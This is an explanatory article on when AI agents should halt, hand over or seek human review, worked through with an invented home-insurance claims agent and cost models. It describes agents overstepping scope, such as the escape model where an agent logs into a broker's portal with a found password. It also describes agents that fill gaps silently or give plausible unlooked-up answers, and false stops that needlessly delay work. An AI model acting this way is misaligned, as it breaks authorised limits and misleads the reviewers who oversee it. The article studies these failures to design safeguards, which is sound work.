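# Stop conditions and human review points for AI agents: when an agent must halt rather than continue

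## What a review point does and what a stop condition does

An AI *agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a mail client or a payment system, so an error in the model's text can lead to a wrong payment. Designers have two main ways to hold an agent back while it works. A *review point* is a place in the workflow where a person must judge an output or a proposed action before anyone uses it. A *stop condition* is a stated condition under which the agent takes no further action until the condition itself has cleared. Both can pause the work and send someone a message, but a reviewer's approval ends a review, while a stop condition holds until whatever was missing has arrived.

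An invented home insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent reads the claim file, looks up the customer's policy in the insurer's database, drafts a recommendation to pay, reduce or reject the claim, and can issue the payment. An employee, the claims handler, reviews every payment before it goes out. The insurer is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The insurer has authorised the agent to settle household claims of up to €5,000. The actions, targets and limits a principal authorises are the agent's *scope*, which is distinct from what its tools make possible. The payment tool here would accept €50,000.

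### How an agent reaches the outside world

A model produces only text, which can include a request to run a tool with particular arguments, such as fetching a policy by its number. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks its next step. The harness also keeps the state of the work and can refuse a call or end the run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that without added limits, this loop of tool calls can repeat indefinitely, run up costs or keep spawning sub-agents. Harnesses in commercial use therefore cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time.

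An *effect* is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted file. Many tool calls have no effect. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents hold back when they should, sorts tools into three kinds: lookup tools read, verify tools check whether a requirement holds, and commit tools change something. Of the 541 tools in its simulated environments, 176 were commit tools.

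The *commit point* is the moment after which the agent can no longer withdraw an effect by itself. For the claims agent, it comes when the bank accepts the transfer. A draft recommendation has no commit point as long as the agent can still delete it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, places "action commit" where a tool call crosses the system's boundary, and describes it as the last point at which the system can block an action without having to compensate for it. Before that point, the harness can block the action by not running the call. Afterwards, somebody has to reverse the effect, and some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be reversed.

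Irreversible effects are rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, found them in 0.8% of actions taken through the company's public interface, as classified by Claude itself. However, nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent built to pay claims will have a higher proportion of irreversible actions.

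The order of steps matters too. Liu and colleagues describe an AI travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat existed. They reported this accurately, but the user was left without a flight. Looking up seats first would have shown that the rebooking was impossible, without changing anything.

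### Two different questions

At a review point, a person decides whether an output or action is acceptable, and the run continues if they approve it. An *approval gate* is a review point placed just before an action, which runs only if the person approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, gives a typical example in which a support agent proposes to cancel a customer's order. The agent has the order number and a working tool, and lacks only a person's approval. Once someone approves, the same run resumes from where it paused.

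A stop condition halts the agent when something it needs to continue is missing. If the insurer's policy database is down, a handler's approval doesn't restore it, so the agent has to wait until the database is back. If a claim lies outside the agent's scope, someone with the authority to extend the scope has to do so. If a recommendation lacks evidence, someone has to supply the evidence or the recommendation has to be dropped. The standard is a *supported recommendation*, in which every material claim traces to evidence that the agent obtained, that applies to the case and that the agent describes accurately.

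The closest published account of such a device is *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which proposes a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies the unmet precondition and leads to a definite way to recover. The precondition depends on the operation the agent is about to run, not on the model's general confidence. A payroll tool, for example, needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. The instruction "give Sarah a bonus" includes no amount or reason, so the agent can't make a valid call even if the model is sure which Sarah the user meant.

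Their scheme has three kinds of gap: a missing input, a state the agent cannot confirm, and a missing authorisation for a binding or high-impact step. The third seems to remove the distinction between an approval gate and a stop condition, because approval supplies the missing authorisation.

One approval can satisfy both a review point and a stop condition if the reviewer is entitled to give the missing permission. For example, a claims handler may approve a payment of €3,000, and the agent needs nothing else to proceed. If the agent proposes €8,000, the handler can judge the amount fair but has no power to raise the agent's limit. Only the insurer, or a manager it has authorised, can decide whether the agent may handle a claim of that size. A system that treats the handler's approval of the amount as permission to exceed the limit lets reviewers gradually widen the agent's scope.

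### Two claims for a burst pipe

In the first claim, a kitchen pipe has burst. The database shows that the policy was in force on the day and covers escaping water, and the file holds photographs and a plumber's invoice. The agent recommends paying €1,640, after deducting the customer's €200 excess. The remaining question is whether the insurer should pay for the whole floor or only the damaged boards, and two competent handlers might disagree. The handler has all the information needed to decide, and can approve the sum, lower it or send it back. Review is enough here, and a stop would only delay the customer.

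The second claim has the same pipe, photographs and invoice as the first, but the policy lookup times out. The file contains last year's policy schedule, so the model takes the cover details from it and drafts the same recommendation for €1,640. The customer had let the policy lapse in March, but the handler checks the arithmetic, finds it correct and approves the recommendation.

A more careful handler might have caught this if the draft had disclosed where its statement about the cover came from. But an agent that fills a gap by assumption typically does so silently, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note, and leaves no log of what it did not know. The handler then sees a finished recommendation that looks exactly like the sound one. A handler who did notice the gap would have to look up the policy, which means clearing the stop condition by hand. The rule that protects the insurer is a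 stop condition that bars the agent from recommending payment unless it has obtained the policy record for the date of the damage. The approve button should stay disabled until that record arrives, either from the tool or from a person who has read it in the database.

### Five responses that often get merged

An agent that is unsure about a step can do more than continue or halt. The table distinguishes five options by what must happen before work can continue.

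| Response | When it fits | What lets the work continue | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The step is in scope and its conditions are present | Nothing further | Reads the claim file |
| Ask for permission | Only the consent of an entitled person is lacking | A yes | Puts a payment of €1,640 to the handler |
| Ask for a missing fact | One identifiable person can supply what is lacking | The fact | Asks the customer for the date of the damage |
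| Stop and hand over | The agent cannot get what is missing by asking or checking | The missing condition, or a person who takes over the case | Reports that the policy lookup keeps failing and passes on the file |
| Refuse | No further fact or permission would make the step right | Nothing; the request has to change | Declines to invent a ground for rejecting a valid claim |

People most easily confuse handing over a task with refusing it. An agent that stops and hands over still considers the task worth doing and leaves the case open for whoever picks it up, while an agent that refuses objects to the request itself. Asking for a missing fact also gets confused with asking for permission, often in a vague message such as "Shall I proceed?" If the agent doesn't know the date of the damage, a yes is worse than no answer because it gives the agent permission to guess.

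Published schemes tend to group several kinds of halt together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. At its fourth level the user is an "approver", whom the agent contacts when it cannot resolve a failure, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. One role may be enough to describe how independent an agent is, but a designer has to separate these three cases because approval settles only the last.

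Usage data suggest that only a small share of an agent's pauses are requests for permission. Anthropic used half a million completed turns to classify the reasons why Claude Code, its programming agent, stops on its own. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. The exact shares may not carry over to an insurer, because Claude itself did the classifying and coding is only one kind of work. Still, a team that tracked only a single figure for pauses would be combining events that need quite different fixes.

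A *missed stop* occurs when an agent continues although it should have halted, as in the second burst-pipe claim. A *false stop* occurs when it halts or asks although it was free and able to continue, for instance by seeking permission to read a file that the insurer had already assigned to it. An agent's *retry budget* is the number of attempts it may make before it has to stop. With no retry budget, a brief network fault causes a false stop, while with an unlimited one the agent can keep calling a service that is down all night.

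An agent that halts must also say so. Liu and colleagues don't count a halt as a success if the agent falls silent halfway through a task; it must say that it is declining or ask for what it needs. This matters in practice because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian explain, an operator without a record cannot tell a competent stop from a crash.

### Who can bring the agent to a halt

The agent can halt itself when the model detects that something is missing. The harness can halt it by refusing a call or enforcing a cap on steps or cost, even if the model has detected nothing. A person can also interrupt the agent. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, although experienced users also let it run without step-by-step approval more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. On the most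 complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people stopped it.

Under Tallam's definition of a pause, execution resumes when a specified condition comes true or when an optional time limit runs out. A pause that can end through a time limit is not a stop condition, because the agent can resume without anyone's input. By contrast, OpenAI advises that systems running security-testing agents should "fail closed" if a review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable, meaning that the action does not run. If the claims agent has a payment waiting for review when the handler goes home on Friday, that payment should still be waiting on Monday.

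### Other vocabularies, and the EU AI Act

The terminology is not settled. OpenAI's guide describes runs that "continue, pause, or stop", where a pause is a wait for someone's approval and an automatic check can stop a run outright. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call every structured pause an "informed abstention", including those that end in approval. Liu and colleagues also count refusals as "abstention". Tallam comes closest to the division between review points and stop conditions, using "escalate" for waiting on a higher authority's decision and "pause" and "defer" for waiting until a condition holds. "Pause" therefore means something close to a review in OpenAI's guide and something close to a stop condition in Tallam's usage. When comparing products or papers, it is more useful to look at what ends the halt than at what the halt is called.

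Article 14 of the EU AI Act draws a related distinction. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use, and its fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, point (d) gives them the power a reviewer needs, which is to decide against using the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Point (e) lets them intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is one in which work can be left unfinished without causing further harm. A claims agent is in a safe state if it halts between drafting and paying, but not if it halts after paying and before recording the payment, because the next person to open the file may pay again.

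Point (e) gives a person the means to halt the system, but unlike a stop condition, it does not specify when the system must halt on its own or what must be true before it restarts. A provider could therefore satisfy point (e) with an agent that never stops by itself.

These duties do not apply yet either. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 August 2028. Even then, the duties would probably not cover the claims agent. According to EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, the Act's high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. EIOPA mentions claims management only as an area where insurers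 already use AI.

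## Choosing between continuing, review and a stop

The handler had everything needed to judge the first burst-pipe claim, but not the claim on the lapsed policy. Comparing the expected costs of continuing, review and a stop shows how much that difference is worth and when it doesn't matter. The amounts are illustrative, and a real insurer would have to estimate its own.

### Three costs for one payment

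The agent has drafted a payment. It can pay at once, put the draft before the handler, or halt until somebody supplies what is missing. Let q be the probability that the draft is wrong, L the loss if a wrong payment goes out, c the cost of one review, d the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches, and s the cost of stopping, which covers the delay and the extra work. The expected costs are then:

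- continuing: qL
- review: c + q(1 − d)L, which is the reviewer's time plus the loss from errors the reviewer misses
- stopping: s, if the insurer settles the claim correctly afterwards

Suppose L is €10,000, c is €20 and s is €150. Normally, 2% of drafts are wrong and the handler catches 80% of the wrong drafts. When the policy database is down, the agent guesses at the cover and 30% of drafts are wrong. The handler catches only 10% of these wrong drafts, because the handler still sees only the draft.

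| | Normal running | Policy database down |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | €200 | €3,000 |
| Review | €60 | €2,720 |
| Stop | €150 | €150 |

Review is the cheapest option in normal running, and stopping is by far the cheapest during the outage. Review during the outage still saves €280 compared with paying unchecked, so a team that compared only those two options would keep the review, at eighteen times the cost of a stop.

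Either of the two changes between the columns would have made review cost more than the €150 for a stop. If the error rate rose to 30% but the handler still caught 80% of errors, review would cost €620. If the error rate stayed at 2% but the catch rate fell to 10%, review would cost €200. During the outage, the handler would have to catch about 96% of wrong drafts for review to cost no more than a stop, which is hardly possible when the handler doesn't have the record that contains the error.

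The result doesn't depend on the high value of L, which is several times the €1,640 at issue. With a loss of €2,000, review still costs least in normal running (€28), and stopping still costs least during the outage (€150, against €560 for review). The outage figure slightly understates the cost of stopping, because the claim still has to go through ordinary review once the record is back, but adding €60 for that review leaves stopping far cheaper. In normal running there is nothing to wait for, so the €150 is the cost of a handler working through the claim afresh.

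### What the reviewer can see

The practical rule is to stop when the reviewer can neither supply what is missing nor see that it is missing.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to make the same point more precisely. It models an AI that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It proves that if the person observes nothing relevant beyond what the AI observes, there is an optimal way to play in which the AI never waits and only acts or switches itself off. The proof assumes that waiting for approval has no downside, that the person is rational and that both sides want the same outcome. A real handler can still catch a mistake that the model made despite having all the facts, so the example uses a catch rate of 10% rather than zero.

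The same paper gives a small example in which asking helps because the person has information the AI lacks. She wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, but only the AI knows which system its deletion code fits. Old code fails harmlessly on a new system, but new code crashes an old one. The best policy is to run old code immediately and ask before running new code. This earns 1.75 points on average, compared with 1 point for always asking.

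Evidence from prediction tasks supports this. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that algorithms often outperformed people on average, but human judgement could still improve predictions for particular cases. Experts helped by distinguishing cases that the algorithm could not, often using information missing from its training data. A handler who has visited the flat has such information about the floor, but not about the policy.

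Published rules for handing decisions to people often compare only two options, so they miss the difference between the two burst-pipe claims. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule that an agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 minus the cost of the person's labour divided by the cost of an error. If the labour costs €20 and an error costs €10,000, that threshold is 99.8%. The agent is right 98% of the time in normal running and 70% of the time during the outage, so it would send both claims to the handler. The rule can't separate them because it defines the person's answer as correct.

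Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption. In this purely theoretical treatment, review is worthwhile if the probability of an error exceeds the probability that an error survives review plus the cost of review divided by the loss. During the outage, the first figure is 30% and the sum is 27.2%, so review is still narrowly worthwhile. A designer has to include stopping in the comparison to see that continuing and review are both poor options.

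An inaccurate reviewer can make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, calculated a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, below which passing cases to reviewers would lower overall accuracy. The measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

The catch rate also depends on how hard the reviewer chooses to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes this choice by weighing the effort of checking against the personal consequences of an error, which may be much smaller than the employer's losses. In this model, a tiny difference in checking ability can move a worker from careful checking to none, even if the worker is rational and judges the AI's quality correctly. So if missing records make errors harder to find, handlers may stop checking altogether,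 and the catch rate can fall much further than the added difficulty would suggest.

### When the answer flips

The loss L depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. If only L changes, the cheapest options are as follows.

| Loss from a wrong action | Normal running | Policy database down |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | Continue (€2) | Continue (€30) |
| €1,000 | Continue (€20) | Stop (€150) |
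| €10,000 | Review (€60) | Stop (€150) |
| €50,000 | Stop (€150) | Stop (€150) |

In normal operation, review is the best choice for losses between €1,250 and €32,500. During the outage, review is never the cheapest option. Continuing is cheapest for losses below €500 and stopping is cheapest above that, while review becomes cheaper than unchecked payment only above €667.

So an outage need not stop all work. A handler can correct a draft for a few euros, so the agent can keep assessing the photographs and checking the invoice, then stop just before the payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agent actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. It argues that once an agent has taken an action that can't be exactly reversed, no better model, planner or prompt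 can remove the loss. Designers can reduce it only by changing the tools or by moving irreversible steps later. If the insurer's payment system held each transfer for a day, and the harness rechecked the policy and cancelled wrong transfers within that day, L might drop from €10,000 to €100. The agent could then continue even with the database down.

A step that costs little can still lead to a large loss. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an early irreversible action limits later corrections, and that later steps build on any assumption the agent made earlier. An email telling the customer that the policy covers the damage costs nothing to send, but the customer may order a new floor because of it, so L for the email has to include the cost of that floor.

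Delay, by contrast, weakens the case for stopping. During the outage, stopping is the cheapest option until s passes €2,720. Suppose the family can't live in the flat and the insurer pays €250 a day for a hotel, in addition to the original one-off €150. Stopping is then cheapest for ten days, and on the eleventh review becomes cheaper, even though the handler still can't see the policy. Long before that, it makes sense to pay someone to find the record. Having it reduces the expected cost of review from €2,720 to €60, so the insurer could spend up to €2,660 on the search. Where halting itself does damage, s may be the largest figure from the start.

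In normal operation, the best choice changes if a handler can assess the claim from scratch for less than €60, because review then costs more than the full human assessment it was meant to avoid.

Guidance for developers tends to sort actions by potential loss alone. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies an operator when it takes medium-risk actions, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. A payment falls in the approval tier whether the policy database is up or down, so both burst-pipe claims would go to the handler. The tiers are a sensible way to place reviews, but they need a separate rule for missing information. AWS also advises sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer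 or falling back to a safe default. During an outage, a second reviewer with the same draft adds little, and the safe default is not to pay.

If the agent takes many small actions, someone must decide how many to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors feed into its later actions. If errors didn't spread this way, the cheapest policy would be to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. When errors do spread, the harm per action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed, so some should be reviewed even if the agent's errors cost less than a review. In one low-stakes example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. For the claims agent, an unreviewed payment costs €200 on average and a review costs €20, so every payment should be reviewed.

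### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Choosing by expected value is older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut could act, ask the user or do nothing. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted help with scheduling.

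Each option has two values on a scale from 0 to 1, one if the user wants the help and one if not. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, an option's expected value is p times the first value plus (1 − p) times the second. Plotted against p, each option's expected value is a straight line, and the best option at any p is the one whose line is highest at that p.

For example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0 and 1 in the same two cases. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases because it takes a moment of the user's attention. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then doing nothing is best when p is below 0.2, asking is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and acting is best above 0.8.

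These thresholds depend on circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. If that raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for acting falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The threshold rises when the user is deep in other work and minds the interruption more. If questions become so irritating that their value falls below 0.5, and the other values stay at their original levels, asking is no longer best at any probability. The system should then do nothing when the probability is below 0.5 and act when it is above. Likewise, review was no longer the best choice in the claims comparison once the handler could not catch the errors.

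LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz notes that choosing thresholds implies a set of values, even if the user never states them. Working out those values is a useful way to check a rule such as "ask a person below 90% confidence". Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, 90% is right if an error costs ten times as much as a review. For the claims agent, an error costs 500 times as much, so 90% is too low.

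The scheme applies only partly to agents. LookOut asked users what they wanted, which they could answer. The claims agent can likewise ask the handler whether to pay for the whole floor. But asking a person who has no access to the record can't settle whether the customer let the policy lapse. Horvitz's principle of "doing less" helps more in that situation. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the claims agent can hand over a finished damage assessment and leave the question of cover open.

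### Asking now or looking further

Recent work on language-model agents has revived this approach under the name *value of information*, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the agent learns something before making it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work from the 1950s and 1960s. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent considers the possible answers to each question it might ask and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the result isn't positive for any question, the agent acts on what it already knows.

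The method can reduce the number of questions an agent asks without hurting the outcome. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested one such agent, REVOIR, on tasks where users had not fully stated their preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about one fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked.

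An agent may also do better to wait before asking for help, since its next step might turn up the answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which one must choose when to stop gathering evidence and decide. A small model works through a task step by step, and after each step the system updates its estimate of the probability that the model will succeed. At any step, the system can pass the task to a stronger model for a fixed fee. A short-sighted rule compares passing the task on now with letting the small model finish alone. The optimal rule also counts the value of seeing one more step before deciding, and a designer computes it by working backwards from the last step.

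In Shaikh's simulation, the small model succeeded on 60% of tasks and the stronger one on 90%, and the fee for handing a task to the stronger model was 15% of the cost of a wrong answer. The short-sighted rule required an 82.8% chance of success at the first step, so it handed over 62% of tasks immediately. The optimal rule let the small model continue unless its estimated chance of success fell below a threshold of 2–8%, then required a 75% chance at the final step. It handed over 40% of tasks, reached 96.0% accuracy against 93.4% for the short-sighted rule, and cost less. Shaikh warns against reading much into the accuracy levels, because the simulated stronger model did equally well on easy and hard tasks. A first test with real coding models used a single fixed threshold, so it did not test the optimal rule.

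The pattern suits an agent with a commit point, even though Shaikh's system hands over to another model rather than a person. The agent can continue despite serious doubts while each step is reversible, uses few resources and provides new evidence. It should have to pass a strict test just before making the payment. If a policy lookup keeps timing out, the agent gets no evidence about the cover, so it has much less reason to continue.

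All of these rules depend on a sound estimate of the probability of error. Shaikh tested what happens without one by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often. The draft based on last year's policy schedule is an error of this kind, because nothing in it looks doubtful.

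Models are unreliable at estimating their own accuracy and at deciding when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, all older than today's leading ones, decisions such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. The researchers told each model how accurate its information was and recorded whether it went ahead or escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards escalating at every accuracy level. Without the accuracy information, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

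Instructions helped some models. When the penalty for a wrong decision was four times that for an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time. Including the penalties in its instructions raised that to 63.9%, and also letting it reason at length raised it to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was right nearly every time when given the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

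The claims agent would have to distinguish a 99.8% chance of being right from a 98% chance, which is a far finer distinction than these models could make. This is another reason to tie the stop to the policy record, which the harness can check, rather than to the model's confidence.

### Risk that builds up over repeated attempts

The cost comparison covers a single decision, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try dozens of times to get around it. If the policy lookup fails, the claims agent may repeat it, try another table, and eventually go outside its scope by logging in to a broker's portal with a password it found in the claim file.

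*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models such a run as a series of attempts. An attempt can end the run by completing the task within scope, stopping safely, or producing an effect outside the scope, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise the run continues. The *hazard* of each ending is the probability that a run still under way ends that way at the next attempt. The hazards compete because a run that has stopped safely can no longer escape.

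Let e be the hazard of escape and h the sum of all the hazards. The run survives its first t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − h)^(t−1) and then escapes at attempt t with probability e. Adding this up over K attempts gives the probability of an escape within K attempts:

(e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

With no limit on the number of attempts, the probability approaches e/h, the share of escape in the total hazard.

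The risk of escape comes mostly from tasks that the agent can't finish. Suppose an agent cannot complete a task within its scope and has a 1% chance of escape at each attempt. If it never stops, escape is the only possible ending, and 63% of runs escape by the hundredth attempt. If it also has a 5% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, about 17% of runs escape. When the database works and each attempt has a 30% chance of completing the task, only about 3% of runs escape, even if the agent never stops by itself.

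Bouke splits the escape hazard into two factors: how often the agent attempts something outside its scope, and how often the environment allows the attempt to succeed. Halving either factor halves the hazard. An insurer can reduce the second factor by removing passwords from its claim files.

| Impossible task | Escapes within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape hazard 1%, no stopping | 10% | 63% | 100% |
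| Escape hazard 0.5%, no stopping | 5% | 39% | 100% |
| Escape hazard 1%, 5% chance of stopping | 8% | 17% | 17% |

Tighter permissions help most in short runs, while an agent's readiness to stop matters most in long ones. If there is no chance that the agent will stop or be shut down from outside, tighter permissions only delay an escape, unless they reduce the risk of escape to zero.

The formula also gives a retry budget. If the insurer tolerates an escape probability of ε, the largest admissible number of attempts is

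ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

For a tolerance of 10%, the agent can make 10 attempts if it never stops and 14 if it has the 5% chance of stopping. Halving the escape hazard instead would allow 21. For a tolerance of 20%, the agent that never stops can make 22 attempts, while the one that sometimes stops needs no cap because its escape probability never exceeds 17%.

These budgets assume that the hazards stay the same across attempts, which is doubtful. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assumes that a failed search never raises the chance that the next one succeeds. An agent that has run out of permitted routes may also be more likely to try forbidden ones. If the escape hazard is 1% on each of the first five attempts and 5% on each one after that, an agent that never stops escapes within 10 attempts in 26% of runs, compared with 10% if the hazard stayed at 1%. Bouke adds that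 hazards may change when the agent knows how many attempts it has left, so an estimate made under one budget may not hold under another. None of the 102 evaluations Bouke examined published enough data to estimate all the hazards, so for now a designer has to measure them or choose a cautious cap.

A stop counts only if the harness ends the run. If the software keeps the run going after the model tries to give up, the hazard of a safe stop is zero. A tolerance set for one run can also be far too generous for many, and a database outage affects every open claim at once. If ten claims agents run independently, each with a 10% chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is 65%.

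The cost comparison also applies to a single further attempt. If an escape costs €10,000, an attempt with a 1% escape hazard has an expected loss of €100. Success would save the €150 cost of a stop, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of working. This threshold applies when the model is free to choose what to try next. If the harness only repeats the same database query, the model cannot look for another way in, and the insurer can afford several tries.

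## When a tool is missing, failing or returning nothing useful

When the policy database doesn't deliver a record, the right response depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fault | A timeout or a "too many requests" error | Repeat the same call within the retry budget |
| Lasting failure | The same error on every attempt | Use a substitute that the designer named in advance, or stop |
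| Missing capability | No tool on the agent's list does the job | Stop before starting |
| Useless answers | Calls succeed, but the results don't answer the question | Disable the tool after a set number, then treat it as a lasting failure |

A first timeout doesn't show whether a fault is temporary or lasting. The harness can find out only by retrying, and should treat the fault as lasting once the retry budget runs out. Retrying can't help when a capability is missing, but this is visible from the tool list before the agent starts. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark between insufficient tools, which agents can recognise before starting, and tool failures, which they discover only along the way.

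Useless answers are the hardest to detect because the tool reports no error. If an insurance database returns "no policy found", the customer may have no policy, or the search index may be broken. An agent that assumes there is no policy could reject a valid claim. The harness can check by looking up a policy that is known to exist. If that search also returns nothing, the tool has failed.

### Retrying, and giving up too early

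An agent can often get past a fault by retrying. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which studies how agents recover from tool errors, describes a run in which a customer lookup returned "too many requests". The agent repeated the call and it worked. In a different task, another agent searched for a customer by name and postcode, received one malformed response, and immediately transferred the case to a person. It could have searched by email address instead. For the claims agent, a false stop like this would cost €150.

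The harness should retry a failed call itself, unchanged and with a longer pause each time, so that the model has no reason to look for another way to get access.

Only lookups are safe to repeat automatically. A payment that timed out may still have gone through, so the harness has to check whether the payment exists before sending it again. Whether an agent may retry is therefore separate from whether a retry would work. *RetryBench* (2026) makes this distinction in its experiments on OpenAI's models.

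### When a substitute is worse than a failure

Once the retry budget runs out, the agent may use another tool only if the designer has named it in advance as equivalent for that purpose. An equivalent tool provides the same information for the same date and applies the same checks. A standby copy of the policy database could qualify if it updates every few minutes.

Last year's policy schedule isn't an adequate substitute for the database lookup, because it shows what the policy covered last year but not whether it was still in force on the day of the damage. The insurer may never have written that check down as a separate step, since the lookup always included it. An agent that uses the schedule instead could therefore skip the check without breaking any written instruction.

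When a lookup fails, the schedule fills what would otherwise be a visible gap, so the draft looks complete. This is why the handler in the earlier cost example caught so few wrong drafts during the outage.

Substituting one tool for another can do even more damage when the tools change something. Suppose the insurer's claims payment tool verifies that the bank account belongs to the customer, but a general transfer tool does not. If the claims payment tool fails and the agent uses the transfer tool instead, the money goes out and the file shows a settled claim, but nobody has verified the account.

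The model is badly placed to judge during a run whether a substitute is equivalent to the original tool, because the tool's description may not mention every check it performs. The people responsible for the process should list the acceptable substitutes separately for each use. A year-old copy of the customer's record may be good enough for finding a phone number but not for establishing cover.

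Tools can help by labelling stale data. edgar.tools, which supplies company filings to AI models, describes a response that includes a warning that the data are 244 days old and an instruction not to report the counts as current. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and such a warning works only if the model follows it. For a policy record, the harness can compare the dates itself and reject a stale copy.

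### How often agents continue without a required tool

Designers can't rely on an agent to notice that it lacks a tool. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues present FeasiGen, a method for making solvable tasks impossible. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks with a fixed set of tools, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks. Two annotators examined 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% could not be completed with the remaining tools. An earlier benchmark, ToolBeHonest (2024), relied on experts to inspect the tasks and mark what was missing.

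The researchers told nine models to judge, before starting, whether each task was feasible, and to reply with a stop signal if a required tool was missing. GPT-5.5 did best but continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B continued on 73.9%. The customer-service tasks, set in retail and air travel, are the closest to claims handling. GPT-5.5 continued on 35.5% of those and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 93.5%.

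A model that is good at finishing tasks isn't necessarily good at stopping. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks but continued on more than half of the impossible ones. Larger Qwen models stopped more reliably than smaller ones, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stopped less reliably than the 70-billion-parameter version. Across the nine models, failed attempts used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as early stops.

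Cheng and colleagues also checked 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task. In 91% of them, the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The researchers treat these as correct answers that the models may have memorised during training. But for all nine models, their count of such answers equals the number of tasks on which the model continued, so it may include wrong answers. In either case, the model gave a plausible answer without looking it up, as in the claim on the lapsed policy. A harness can catch this by checking its own log for a successful lookup.

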